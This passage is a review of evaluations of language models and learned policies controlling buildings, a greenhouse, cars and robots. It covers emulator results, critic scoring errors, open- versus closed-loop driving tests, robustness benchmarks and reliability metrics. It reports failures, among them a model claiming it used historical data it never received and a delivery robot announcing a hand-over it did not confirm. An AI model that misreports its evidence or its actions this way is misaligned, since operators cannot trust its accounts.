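GPT-5's prompt also contained engineering advice: fan and pump power rise with the cube of speed, extra water flow usually takes less energy than extra fan speed, and one zone damper should stay fully open. GPT-5's first run fits the second tip well, since the fan used 25.6 kWh less than in the baseline and the pump used 13.2 kWh more. Shioda and colleagues did not test the prompt without this advice. Such a test would be worthwhile because, in the water-tank experiment described earlier, a sample answer in the prompt supplied much of the model's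 solution. An engineer could also add the advice to the baseline's rules.

The reinforcement-learning controller had its own advantage because it was trained in the same emulator used to test it. In a real building, it would have to cope with differences from the emulator. The study did not compare GPT-5 with model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead using a model of the building.

### Why an almost perfect scorer picked the wrong actions

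Shioda and colleagues also tried to train a smaller model that could run on a building's own computers. The training required a score for each action the model proposed. One possible scorer was the critic, a part of the reinforcement-learning system that predicts the total future reward after an action. The critic scores an action in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

The alternative was to restore the emulator to a saved state, apply the proposed action for five minutes, let the reinforcement-learning controller run the rest of the day and add up the rewards. The emulator contains no randomness, so one such rollout gives the action's exact return under those conditions. A rollout takes about 0.9 seconds, roughly 9,500 times as long as the critic.

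To check the critic, the researchers collected 470 different actions that the smaller model had proposed in 30 saved states, about 16 per state. The critic's predictions had a correlation of 0.9995 with the true returns, but it picked the best available action in only 7 of the 30 states, compared with about two expected from choosing at random.

The correlation was so high because it mostly reflected differences between states. At 8:20 there are 116 decisions left in the day and at 17:20 there are only 8, so total future reward varies greatly with the time. A single five-minute action changes it very little. Suppose action A has a true return of 200.0 in the morning and 20.0 in the late afternoon, and action B is better by 0.3 both times. A critic that scores A 0.4 too high and B 0.2 too low gives these results:

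| | True return | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Morning, action A | 200.0 | 200.4 |
| Morning, action B | 200.3 | 200.1 |
| Afternoon, action A | 20.0 | 20.4 |
| Afternoon, action B | 20.3 | 20.1 |

The critic prefers the worse action both times, but the correlation between the two columns is above 0.9999.

When the correlation is r, the error left after the best straight-line fit has a standard deviation √(1 − r²) times that of the returns, or about 3% for r = 0.9995. An error of this size hardly matters for telling morning from afternoon, but it can be far larger than the difference in return between two actions at 8:20.

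When comparing two actions in the same state, the critic ranked them correctly 69% of the time. The actions it chose scored 0.30 reward points lower on average than the best action available. By comparison, the smaller model's proposals during training were on average about 0.5 points worse than the reinforcement-learning controller's actions. The critic may have made errors because it had learned from actions close to those of its own controller. More than three quarters of the smaller model's proposals were further from the critic's training data than 95% of a reference sample, though Shioda and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that the distance caused the errors.

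The lesson applies to any system that scores proposed actions and carries out the one with the highest score. Engineers should test the scorer on actions proposed in the same state, because a correlation across a whole day mostly measures whether the scorer can identify the time of day. They also need to compare controllers on the same days, because electricity use depends heavily on the weather whichever controller is running.

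### Why fine-tuning did not help the smaller model

With the critic ruled out, Shioda and colleagues used the exact rollout scores to fine-tune gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 21 billion parameters. For each of 30 saved states, the model wrote groups of 16 answers. Training made high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The 200 training steps used 12,800 answers and took 52 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

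The smaller model used 5.6% more electricity than the rule-based baseline before the training and 6.3% more afterwards. Time within the temperature range fell from 83.0% to 79.8%, and CO2 compliance from 88.2% to 87.5%. With only one run before and one after, these small declines could be due to chance, but there was no sign of improvement.

Exact scores can help only if the model produces some good actions to reinforce. On average, the best of each 16 answers was about as good as the reinforcement-learning controller's action and didn't improve during training. Each score also covers all seven commands together, so a bad score doesn't show whether the fan was too fast or the water valve too far open.

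To choose a better combination, the model has to predict what each command will do. Shioda and colleagues tested this ability directly in 12 saved states. They set one actuator lower or higher, left the other six alone and asked each model to predict the temperature and CO2 in each zone five minutes later. A prediction counted as correct if it got the direction of the difference right and the difference was large enough to matter. Neither model could reason before answering.

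GPT-5 got 37% to 98% of the directions right, depending on the actuator and the quantity. The smaller model got at most 2% right, both before and after fine-tuning, mostly because it predicted the same or almost the same value for both settings. In one case, opening the outdoor-air damper wider lowered CO2 by 63 ppm, but the smaller model predicted 970.15 ppm either way.

That test understates how well the smaller model worked as a controller, because in the office it could reason before acting. With reasoning, its accuracy on these effects was 42 to 60% before fine-tuning and 43 to 59% after, so the training had still not taught it how the building responds. After training, it reduced the fan speed in a zone that was already too warm and wrote, "But we don't have dynamic model. We'll assume it's okay."

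Poor prediction is a plausible explanation for the failure, but the experiment doesn't prove it. This was one training run with one set of settings, and more answers per state or longer training might have worked. The 30 training states also came from the reinforcement-learning controller's runs, in which zones rarely fell below 25.8 °C. When the smaller model controlled the office, temperatures sometimes dropped to 21 °C. DAgger was designed to fix this kind of mismatch. However, the model's proposals did not improve in the training states either, so the mismatch alone can't explain the result.

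The same team had more success with a simpler plant, a thermal energy store, where the model chose from a short list of actions and simple arithmetic gave the next state. Fine-tuning brought the model within 0.7% of the best possible result. For a building with many interacting actuators, Shioda and colleagues propose first training the model to predict the next state, then fine-tuning it on rewards.

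### Three kinds of help in a real greenhouse

Rasheed and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in the small Norwegian greenhouse described earlier, which has a real heater and fan and a live plant that changes as it grows. They tested the model with only a prompt, with a database of earlier runs, and with a predictor that forecast the effect of possible settings. The predictor was a simple linear model, a neural network or a physical model with a learned correction.

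All versions of the GPT-4o controller could follow a changing target temperature, but adding a database or a predictor didn't reliably make them more accurate. With only a prompt, GPT-4o used a few heater levels and made little use of the fan. With the database, it more often chose settings near zero or full power. With a predictor, it tried more heater levels, but some versions still oscillated close to the target. The database version and the version with the neural-network predictor had the lowest average errors. No version was best at both accuracy and saving energy.

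The versions with a predictor responded most to an instruction to use the fan as little as possible. They also lost the most accuracy when the target temperature fell, because the fan was the main way to cool the greenhouse.

The published examples show that access to good evidence doesn't guarantee a good decision. In one, the temperature was 27 °C and the target 30 °C. The neural-network predictor gave these forecasts with the fan off:

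| Heater power | Forecast temperature |
|---|---|
| 0% | 26.80 °C |
| 50% | 28.43 °C |
| 80% | 28.93 °C |
| 100% | 30.08 °C |

GPT-4o chose 80% power, explaining that full power could overshoot the 30 °C target. The forecast overshoot at full power was only 0.08 °C, while the forecast for 80% was more than a degree too low. The published summary still lists 80% as the setting closest to the target. A line of ordinary code that picked the setting with the forecast nearest the target would have chosen full power.

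The failure described earlier, in which the model cited "historical data" it had never received, occurred in the database version. The first query returned the start and end times of the earlier MPC run. The second, which should have fetched the temperatures and heater settings, never ran, so the model had none of that data. Rasheed and colleagues suggest blocking any action until the query has returned at least one row. This is one of several checks that software can make before a command reaches the plant.

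Such a rule would catch missing evidence but not weak evidence. In the example that Rasheed and colleagues present as a success, the query returned data and the model chose about 30% heat to warm the greenhouse from 27.1 to 27.34 °C. The published sample of that data contains no heater setting below 42%. At 27.3 °C, almost the same temperature, the earlier controller had used full power. Other rows may have supported the model's choice, but counting rows would not show whether they did.

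In *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) compared GPT-4o with MPC and reinforcement learning in the same greenhouse. MPC had the lowest average error. Reinforcement learning was somewhat less accurate, and the language-model versions varied widely. The temperature sensor was only accurate to within 0.5 °C, and the researchers concluded that they could not call any controller clearly superior.

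The controllers differed more clearly in energy use. When fan and heater use carried no penalty, the reinforcement-learning controller kept the fan on almost all the time, so the heater also had to run continuously. The temperature was smooth, but the controller was heating and cooling at once. The best language-model version tracked the target much as MPC did but used the heater and fan more.

Several details of the comparison put MPC at a disadvantage:

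- **Plant model.** MPC planned with the simple linear model, while some GPT-4o versions had the more accurate predictors.
- **Measurements.** Every GPT-4o prompt included the outside temperature. MPC's linear model used only past inside temperatures and past commands.
- **Objective.** The energy-saving version of MPC paid a penalty for both the heater and the fan, and it sometimes heated too little as a result. The published GPT-4o prompt asked only for minimal fan use.
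- **Number of attempts.** The paper lists eleven language-model versions and two of MPC. Picking the best of eleven gives the language model more chances to look good by luck.

MPC had the lowest average error despite these handicaps, which makes its result more impressive. A fairer rerun would give MPC the neural-network predictor and the outside temperature, penalise every controller for the same things, and choose the GPT-4o version before the final test.

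The language model took less effort to set up. Reinforcement learning needed a reward function and 100,000 simulated training steps, while GPT-4o needed no training for the task, although the versions with a predictor relied on existing models. Rasheed and colleagues judged that GPT-4o took little effort to implement, which could matter for a small plant where a few tenths of a degree make no difference.

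### A 47.9% saving in a working office

The largest published saving comes from an occupied office. In *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025), a generative AI model chose temperature set points for the air conditioning based on indoor and outdoor temperatures, the occupants' locations, past data and the office workers' comfort ratings. The paper reports energy savings of up to 47.92% and comfort improvements of up to 26.36% compared with "baseline operation".

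The survey *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial covered two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks, and that the 47.9% saving came from a condition in which the language model worked alone. Two papers describe this trial, but the later one reanalyses the same experiment, so they count as one piece of field evidence.

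GPT-5's 7% was measured against an efficient sequence of rules, while the office trial's 47.9% was measured against baseline operation, and a poorly run office leaves much more energy to save. The two figures therefore don't show that the office model was the better controller. If a system cools an office for twelve hours a day and people are there for eight, a timer could save up to about a third of the energy. Conventional methods have also achieved large savings over ordinary operation. Sawada and colleagues cite an MPC trial in another real office that cut heating and cooling energy by 40% over two months. The 40% and 47.9% have different baselines too, so they can't show which method is better, but the MPC trial shows that a saving of this size doesn't require a language model.

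Researchers also can't rerun the same day in a real office with a different controller. Cooler weather or a few more people working from home could cut energy use whatever controls the air conditioning. Sawada and colleagues used regression analysis to adjust for outdoor conditions and occupancy, and report that the result remained. This is much better than comparing raw electricity bills, but regression can adjust only for what the researchers measured, so open windows or lighter clothing could still have affected the result. Alternating the model with a good conventional controller in the same office, over enough days for differences in weather to average out, would be more convincing.

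"Up to" also means that both headline figures are best results rather than averages. The highest energy saving and the greatest comfort improvement may have occurred under different conditions. To decide whether to install the system, an owner would need the average energy saving and comfort improvement under each condition.

The model chose set points, a supervisory role, and throughout the trial it received occupants' ratings that indicated when a room was too warm. Neubauer and colleagues therefore class the trial as human-in-the-loop, not as autonomous control of safety-critical equipment. The result applies to an office where people report discomfort, but it may not apply to an empty building or a server room, where no one would complain about a bad set point.

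### How much of the evidence comes from simulation

The office trial is unusual because it tested a language model in a real building. Neubauer and colleagues found 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning published between January 2023 and March 2026. Fifteen dealt mainly with control. Of those, twelve used only simulation, one analysed past data from a real building, and two were the papers about the office trial.

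Of the 66 studies, four reached a pilot in a real building, and these came from three separate deployments. None described sustained routine use. The reviewers rated none of the studies as ready for industry now, three as close to practical use, including both papers on the office trial, and the other 63 as research only.

The review leaves out preprints, so it probably misses some recent work. It probably also misses some failed deployments that nobody published. One person did all the classification. The ratings involve judgement, but the small number of field trials is unlikely to be a matter of interpretation.

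Simulation dominates partly because a real trial needs a building full of sensors, months of access and willing occupants. Simulation also has the advantage that every controller can face exactly the same weather. But Neubauer and colleagues point out that the simulated control studies they examined did not test real disturbances, network delays, operators who intervene or faulty equipment. A controller that saves 7% in an emulator could lose that advantage in a real building if a damper sticks.

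Even the label "field study" needs checking. One paper reports a field study in which a language model helped control a large hospital's chillers and saved 1.9% more energy than an expert's policy. Neubauer and colleagues found from the paper's methods section that the test took place in a simulator calibrated to the hospital's plant.

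## Testing robots and vehicles in motion rather than on recordings

In a simulated office, a controller's action can change the next temperature it reads, but many tests of driving models are open-loop. They compare the path a model plans with the path a human driver took, then move on to the next recorded frame regardless of where the model would have steered. These tests are inexpensive and repeatable, but a model can score almost as well as a human on them and still fail to drive around a corner.

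### How a small average error can end in a crash

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and the model keeps it pointed 1° to the left of the road's direction. After one second, the car is 17 cm off the human driver's path. An open-loop test records that error and starts the next frame from the human's position again. On a real road, the error would keep growing unless the model corrected it, and after five seconds the car would be 87 cm too far left. A 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has only 85 cm to spare on each side. The model may steer back in time, but an open-loop test doesn't measure whether it does.

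Averages can also hide a few serious errors. Suppose model A is 20 cm off the human driver's path in each of 1,000 frames. Model B is 5 cm off in 990 frames and 5 metres off in the other ten, because it fails to brake for a pedestrian. B's average error is about 10 cm, half of A's, so B ranks first by that measure.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, reports that open-loop scores, which compare a model's plan with a human's recorded driving, often penalise valid alternatives, such as waiting behind a parked van that the human overtook. The other road users in a recording also don't react to the model. Closed-loop scores, which come from letting the model drive in a simulator, are also imperfect because they depend partly on the simulator and on the software that turns a planned path into steering.

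### From open-loop scores to closed-loop driving

Researchers had shown by 2024 that distance from the human driver's path was a poor measure of driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, report that the best open-loop entry in a 2023 planning competition did poorly in closed loop. On another popular data set, a small network matched the best open-loop scores using only the car's own speed and acceleration.

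Wang and colleagues then compared published results for seven driving systems. UniAD had the smallest distance error but the second-worst closed-loop score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two measures, but the correlation calculated from their table is −0.14. With seven systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, works better. It takes a system's four-second plan from one recorded frame, simulates the car following that plan, and checks whether the car collides, leaves the road or makes too little progress. Across eight systems, NAVSIM scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop scores on a set of 220 short simulated routes. The main exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision score but fell from third place on NAVSIM to fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to SafeDrive's caution,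 which led to penalties for driving too slowly.

A high correlation shows that a benchmark ranks systems in roughly the right order, but it doesn't show that any of them drives well. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released models on 269 turns at junctions, using three simulators that rebuild scenes from real driving logs and redraw the camera view from wherever the model has driven. On NAVSIM, four of these models produced plans that succeeded in 86 to 95% of turns under a strict rule, but in closed loop the same four passed only 9 to 68% of turns under a more lenient rule.

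AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, two of the six, are vision-language-action models. The table gives the share of turns passed in each simulator.

| | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| WA-JEPA, best of the six on HUGSIM | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Replay of the recorded human drive | 100% | 89% | 88% |

Models generally did best on the benchmark their developers had used, passing an average of 64% of turns on that benchmark and 36% on others. A model's result in one simulator is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in another, and even weaker evidence of how it will perform on a road.

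In failed turns, the car most often left the road or hit something beside the road. It hit another vehicle in only about one in ten. On 69% of the HUGSIM turns, AutoVLA passed from some starting positions and failed from others, even though the positions differed only slightly.

Gao and colleagues looked for the cause in three other models by changing the car's heading or position at the entrance to the junction. Rotating the car by 4° towards the model's weaker side made it fail between 18 and 32% of the turns it had otherwise passed. Shifting it sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. Rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically less than 2°, made 36 of 71 failed turns succeed. Rotating the same plans by the same angle in a random direction made three succeed.

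Letting a model drive during training helped considerably. Gao and colleagues retrained 5% of the parameters of a lane-keeping model that was not designed for junctions. Training on recordings raised its pass rate in AlpaSim from 19% to 51%, and further training with DAgger, in which the model itself drove, raised it to 76%. After both stages, the model had also improved from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, where it had not trained.

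Training the model to recover from artificial deviations was less useful. It then recovered from 23 of the 27 deviations that the researchers introduced, while a control model trained equally long without the new data recovered from 14. But it passed no more turns when it drove by itself, so a model can evidently learn to pass this kind of test without driving better.

### Understanding a scene and driving through it

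General-purpose language models face a further difficulty because they learned to describe scenes rather than steer through them. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) asked 15 open models 14,000 questions about driving images, then had each model control a simulated car in 100 scenarios. Scores for recognising objects and distances had a rank correlation of 0.66 with driving performance. The correlation was 0.60 for combining information across views and time, and only 0.42 for reasoning about what would happen next.

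ReasonDrive, a model specialised for driving, was the best at predicting what road users would do, with a score of 78.9 against 62.6 for the runner-up, but its driving score was 4.2. The highest-scoring of the 15 models at driving averaged only 12.6, though the scoring is harsh because it multiplies route completion, safety and efficiency.

Better understanding still helps a model drive. Additional training on the types of question that one model answered badly raised its driving score from 0.9 to 8.0, without any training on driving itself. *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (2026) also found that models that answered questions about videos better generally drove more safely. Alpamayo-R1 was an exception, because training on vehicle paths had improved its predicted actions but worsened its answers. A buyer who chose a driving model by its answers could therefore reject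 one that drives well.

Training a model specifically for driving can reduce some failures. According to *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), the language-model-based driver of the same name went off the road in 24% of simulated drives in AlpaSim before reinforcement learning and still did so in 12% afterward.

### How a robot model turns images into movement

Inside a vision-language-action model, a pretrained vision-language model converts the camera images, the instruction and usually the arm's joint positions into numerical features. An output stage then converts these features into movements. Designs differ mainly in the output stage. For example, among the seven models that *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests for robustness, OpenVLA-OFT calculates a series of movements in parallel, while π0.5 uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into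 a smooth sequence.

Most current models output a sequence of actions, called an action chunk, because a large model is too slow to choose each motor command separately. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) distinguishes the prediction horizon (the number of actions in a chunk) from the execution horizon (the number the robot carries out before the model plans again). π0, the predecessor of π0.5, was trained to predict 50 actions but executes only 16 or 25 of them, depending on the robot, according to *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

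The robot runs open-loop while it carries out a chunk of actions. Suppose it executes 50 actions a second, takes a new image after every 25, and keeps moving during the 0.2 seconds the model needs to answer. If someone moves the cup just after an image, the next image comes half a second later and the first corrected movement 0.7 seconds after the cup moved. A part on a conveyor at 0.2 metres per second would travel 14 cm in that time. Taking an image after every 10 actions cuts the delay to 0.4 seconds and the distance to 8 cm, but the model then has to run without a break.

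Shorter chunks cause other problems. *FutureRTC* (2026) reports that they often make motion jerky where one chunk ends and the next begins, while a robot that stops to wait for each answer moves haltingly. Shorter chunks also require more decisions, which gives errors more chances to build up. As a compromise, *πR²* (2026) updates the joint positions at every control step, since they take little computation to process, and updates the slower image features when they are ready. This helps when something pushes the arm, but a change such as a moved cup may be visible only in the images, which update later.

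### What happens when the kitchen changes

LIBERO, the usual benchmark for these models, has 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Leading models complete more than 95% of them. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by barely visible changes in where the objects start. A model can therefore do well by replaying movements it has memorised.

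*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much ten models depend on familiar conditions by changing one thing at a time: the camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects. Changes to the camera and the starting pose had the largest effects. The table compares two models from that study with two newer ones, ABot-M0 from *RoboSeed* (2026) and ME-U0 from *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026). None of the four had trained on the changed versions.

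| Success rate | Standard LIBERO | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| ME-U0 | 99.0% | 70.2% | 75.7% |

The newer models hold up better, although they still lose 23 to 36 points in the two columns on the right. Across all seven kinds of change, ABot-M0 succeeded in 80.0% of trials and ME-U0 in 82.5%, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. But progress is uneven. *X-World* (2026) reports 76.5% overall for its model, which beat OpenVLA-OFT by 41 points when the arm started in a different position but did 16 points worse on noisy images. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 69.2% for another recent model, no better than OpenVLA-OFT.

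Much of the remaining weakness seems to come from narrow training data. In *ZimaBlue* (2026), training on the LIBERO-Plus variations raised success with a moved camera from 58.1% to 95.4%. An owner who knows what will vary can collect examples in advance, but the higher score is little evidence of how well the policy would handle changes that the training left out.

Rewording the instruction did relatively little harm, apparently because the models made little use of it. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success on one set of object-moving tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and models tended to carry out the original task. Zhou and colleagues also found that models followed nearly the same path when the instruction was a string of random letters, and that they reached for the salad dressing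 after the researchers had removed it.

These results also explain why an average over different changes can mislead. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) observes that the required movement usually stays the same when an instruction is reworded or an object is altered, but changes when positions are swapped or the task is new. On LIBERO-PRO, π0 scored 90.5% with changed objects and 90.5% with reworded instructions, but 0% with moved objects and 0% with new tasks. Its average of 54.7% is far from its score in any of these conditions.

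Some newer models still fail in the same way. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports that PatchWAM scored 98.4% on the unchanged tasks, but 8.8% with moved objects and 5.0% with changed tasks. Others have improved substantially. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports 45.0% for its model and 11.0% for π0.5 on a version with redirected instructions and swapped positions.

*RageVLA* (2026) reports an average success rate of 55% on moved objects and changed tasks, compared with 0 to 11% for six earlier models. Its policy receives the positions of detected objects as a separate input. When the researchers gave each object another object's position without changing the images, success on the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. The policy evidently uses the positions rather than just repeating a memorised movement, so it also depends on the detector being right.

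Chen and colleagues tested more of the control loop, using 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. Seven models succeeded in 79 to 97% of undisturbed runs and 40 to 63% of disturbed ones. Late commands reduced success more than missing ones did in every model. On average, models kept 48% of their normal success rate when commands were late and 70% when some never arrived. Testing only lost commands would therefore understate the danger of using a slow model.

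Failures can also appear suddenly as conditions worsen. π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success rate under mild motion blur, 36% under medium blur and less than 1% under strong blur. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95% of undisturbed runs, but in 57% and 50% of disturbed runs respectively, a difference the standard benchmark could not show.

### Language models that direct a robot

Language models can also do the planning and leave the movements to other software. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small wheeled robot that could already map rooms and avoid obstacles. The model looked at photos and maps, then chose actions such as driving to a location, sending a message or waiting. The job was to deliver butter to someone in an office. The researchers also tested parts of the job separately, such as finding the package or noticing that the person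 had moved.

Three people who operated the robot through a web interface completed 95% of the tasks on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37% and GPT-5 with 30%. Each model had 30 runs, so the top two differed by one successful run. Models newer than these 2025 ones may do better.

The models did worst when the robot had to notice that something had not happened. In five attempts each, no model noticed that the recipient had left the marked location and asked where they were. Models were also supposed to wait for the recipient to confirm taking the butter, but did so in only 10% of runs, compared with 67% for people. Grok 4 announced a delivery and docked six seconds later. Claude scored 60% on planning a route in short stages, the best of any model, but Sharrock and colleagues judged this to be mostly luck. Models kept choosing points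 in a straight line through walls, and repeated failed attempts sometimes carried the robot round the corner.

The robot also drove down stairs. Telling the model that it was controlling a wheeled robot made it try to avoid them, but it often mistook stairs for ramps. It once approached some stairs to photograph them as a warning and drove over the edge.

Another approach, closer to offline design, is to have the model write a program that moves the robot. In *RoboInspector*, Ying, Du and colleagues (2025) tested 216 combinations of task, instruction and language model, with 50 trials of each in their main experiment. More detailed instructions helped. For putting rubbish in a bin, the average success rate was 50% when the instruction named only the object and the action, and 69% when it also gave the purpose and the permitted space.

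Combining actions was harder than expected from the success rates for each action. With brief instructions, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 84% of grasping trials, 80% of moving trials and 76% of rotating trials. If these rates were independent, a task that needed all three actions would succeed about 51% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 opened a wine bottle, which needed all three, in 30% of trials. The bottle may be a harder object to handle, but testing each skill alone didn't predict success on the whole task.

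Ying and colleagues sorted the faulty programs into four groups: nonsense, disorder, infeasible and bad pose. Returning a failed program to the model with a description of the fault improved success by up to 35%. The language models in this study are old. *META-Robot* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 45% of the time on the CaP-X robot benchmark, compared with about 32% for Gemini 3 Pro, so models are improving but still fail often.

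Reasoning models can also control an arm directly. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that a model trained to do this had a success rate of 74.4% on standard LIBERO at very high reasoning effort and 21.9% at low effort. At high effort, a third of its runs on the longest tasks ended because the message history filled the available 256,000 tokens.

### When the simulator is also a learned model

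Testing a real robot takes hours of supervision because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. Developers therefore increasingly test policies in a world model, a neural network that receives the robot's action and generates the next camera image. The policy then acts on that image, which makes the test a closed loop, but the results are only as realistic as the outcomes the world model generates for each action.

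Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked in *WorldFailBench* whether policies fail in world models for the same reasons as in the environments these models imitate. They ran five policies on 20 tasks in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots, with 50 attempts per policy at each task. They then repeated the attempts in seven world models from matching starts. Experts labelled each failure by type and by the stage of the task at which it occurred. A second set of runs in RoboTwin showed how much the results varied by chance.

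DW05 was the best world model at comparing success rates. Its success rates had an average correlation of 0.60 with RoboTwin's across the five policies, while a rerun of RoboTwin reached 0.94. For the stage at which policies failed, DW05's correlation was only 0.05, compared with 0.90 for the rerun. The other six world models had correlations of 0.26 or less even for success rates, so they could hardly rank the policies.

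A world model can mislead developers about which part of a policy needs work. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of runs and while placing it in 16%. In a world model called DreamDojo, it failed while grasping the block in 6% of runs and while placing it in 46%. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would work on placing the block, although the policy usually failed to pick it up.

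World models also made policies look less fragile than they were. The researchers found 60 pairs of similar scenes in RoboTwin where a policy's success rate changed sharply from one scene to the other, then measured the change again with new runs. The world models understated it in 95% of comparisons. In one case, rotating a bottle by a further 20° cut the success rate from 100% to zero. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Because the researchers chose pairs with sharp changes, the study can't show how often world models predict failures that would not occur.

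Developers can still use a world model to find situations worth testing, but a policy's success in the model is poor evidence that a robot will cope with them. Before relying on the model, developers should run the same policies on the real robot and compare where and how they fail in each. Real tests are most valuable just outside the conditions in which the policy works well, because the world models were least trustworthy there.

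### From success rates to unattended hours

Even realistic tests usually end too soon to show how a robot would perform over a shift. The driving simulators ran for 20 to 100 seconds at a time, and the full butter delivery had a 15-minute limit. An owner needs to know how long a robot works between human interventions and how much it gets done in that time.

The number of tasks a robot completes per hour and how often it needs help both depend on what happens after a failure. Suppose a robot repeats a 30-second task with a 95% success rate, and a person needs five minutes to clear each failure. A hundred attempts take 50 minutes, and the five failures add another 25, so the robot completes 76 tasks an hour and needs help four times an hour. At 99% success, it completes 108 tasks an hour and needs help about once every 55 minutes. If the 95% robot could clear its own failures in 30 seconds,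 it would complete about 109 tasks an hour without help.

A field report should therefore give the number of completed tasks, the number of interventions and the human time those interventions took, over all the hours the robot was supposed to work. Leaving out the time spent waiting for help would make the first robot appear to complete 114 tasks an hour instead of 76. The report should also count remote corrections, because a person may be steering the robot through difficult moments even when nobody is in the room with it.

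## Measuring repeatability and tolerance of disturbance

A robot that succeeds in 95% of its tasks may drop the same awkward object every time, or it may fail at random on objects it usually handles well. An owner can keep the robot away from an object it always drops, but no simple precaution works against random failures. An engineer can distinguish the two cases only by repeating the same task, and can then change one condition at a time to find out what the controller tolerates.

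### A test procedure

Identical runs come first because every later comparison uses their success rate as a baseline. If a controller succeeds in 90% of identical runs, one failure after a reworded instruction could easily be chance. The table shows the procedure for the heated room, where a successful run might be a simulated day in which the temperature stays within 1 °C of the set point.

| Test | What the engineer changes | Example |
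|---|---|---|
| Identical repeats | Nothing | Ten runs with the same weather and starting temperature |
| Rewording | The wording of an instruction, not its meaning | "Keep it at 18 °C overnight" becomes "18 degrees at night pls" |
| Faults | Whether sensors and tools respond | The thermometer times out or returns an empty reading |
| Changed environment | The form in which the same information arrives | The time appears as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00" |

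The engineer should also record how severe each failure was, because a failure rate doesn't show this. For each failed run, the log should include the largest error, how long it lasted and whether anyone could undo the damage.

### One success in k attempts, or k successes in a row

Two similar-looking measures summarise repeated runs. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

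pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If a policy succeeds on 90% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8) is almost 100%, but the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is only 43%. Pass@8 suits a job where someone can test eight designs and keep the best, while pass^8 suits a heating controller, because working well one day doesn't make up for failing on another.

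Real tasks differ in difficulty, so pass^k has to be calculated for each task and then averaged. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^8 of 90%, whereas an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 43%. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a result for GPT-4o on simulated shop tasks, in which it succeeded in 61% of single attempts and had a pass^8 of 25%. With the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been very dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

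Three runs per task are enough to show that models' results can vary between attempts. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed records of 22 models attempting each of 108 tasks three times, using everyday and professional software. Of the 2,286 combinations of model and task with complete records, 12.5% succeeded every time (pass^3), 65.0% failed every time and 22.5% had mixed results, so 35% succeeded at least once (pass@3). A single attempt succeeded about 24% of the time. About half of that 24% comes from combinations that sometimes fail, which a leaderboard showing only the single-attempt rate would not reveal.

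### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turned a procedure like the one above into twelve metrics. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA, with 165 tasks, requires web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks, excluding the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

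| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do identical runs end the same way, by similar steps and at similar cost? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources |
| Robustness | Does accuracy hold up when conditions change? | Faults, environment, wording |
| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
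| Safety | How often does the agent break a rule, and how serious is it? | Compliance, severity of harm |

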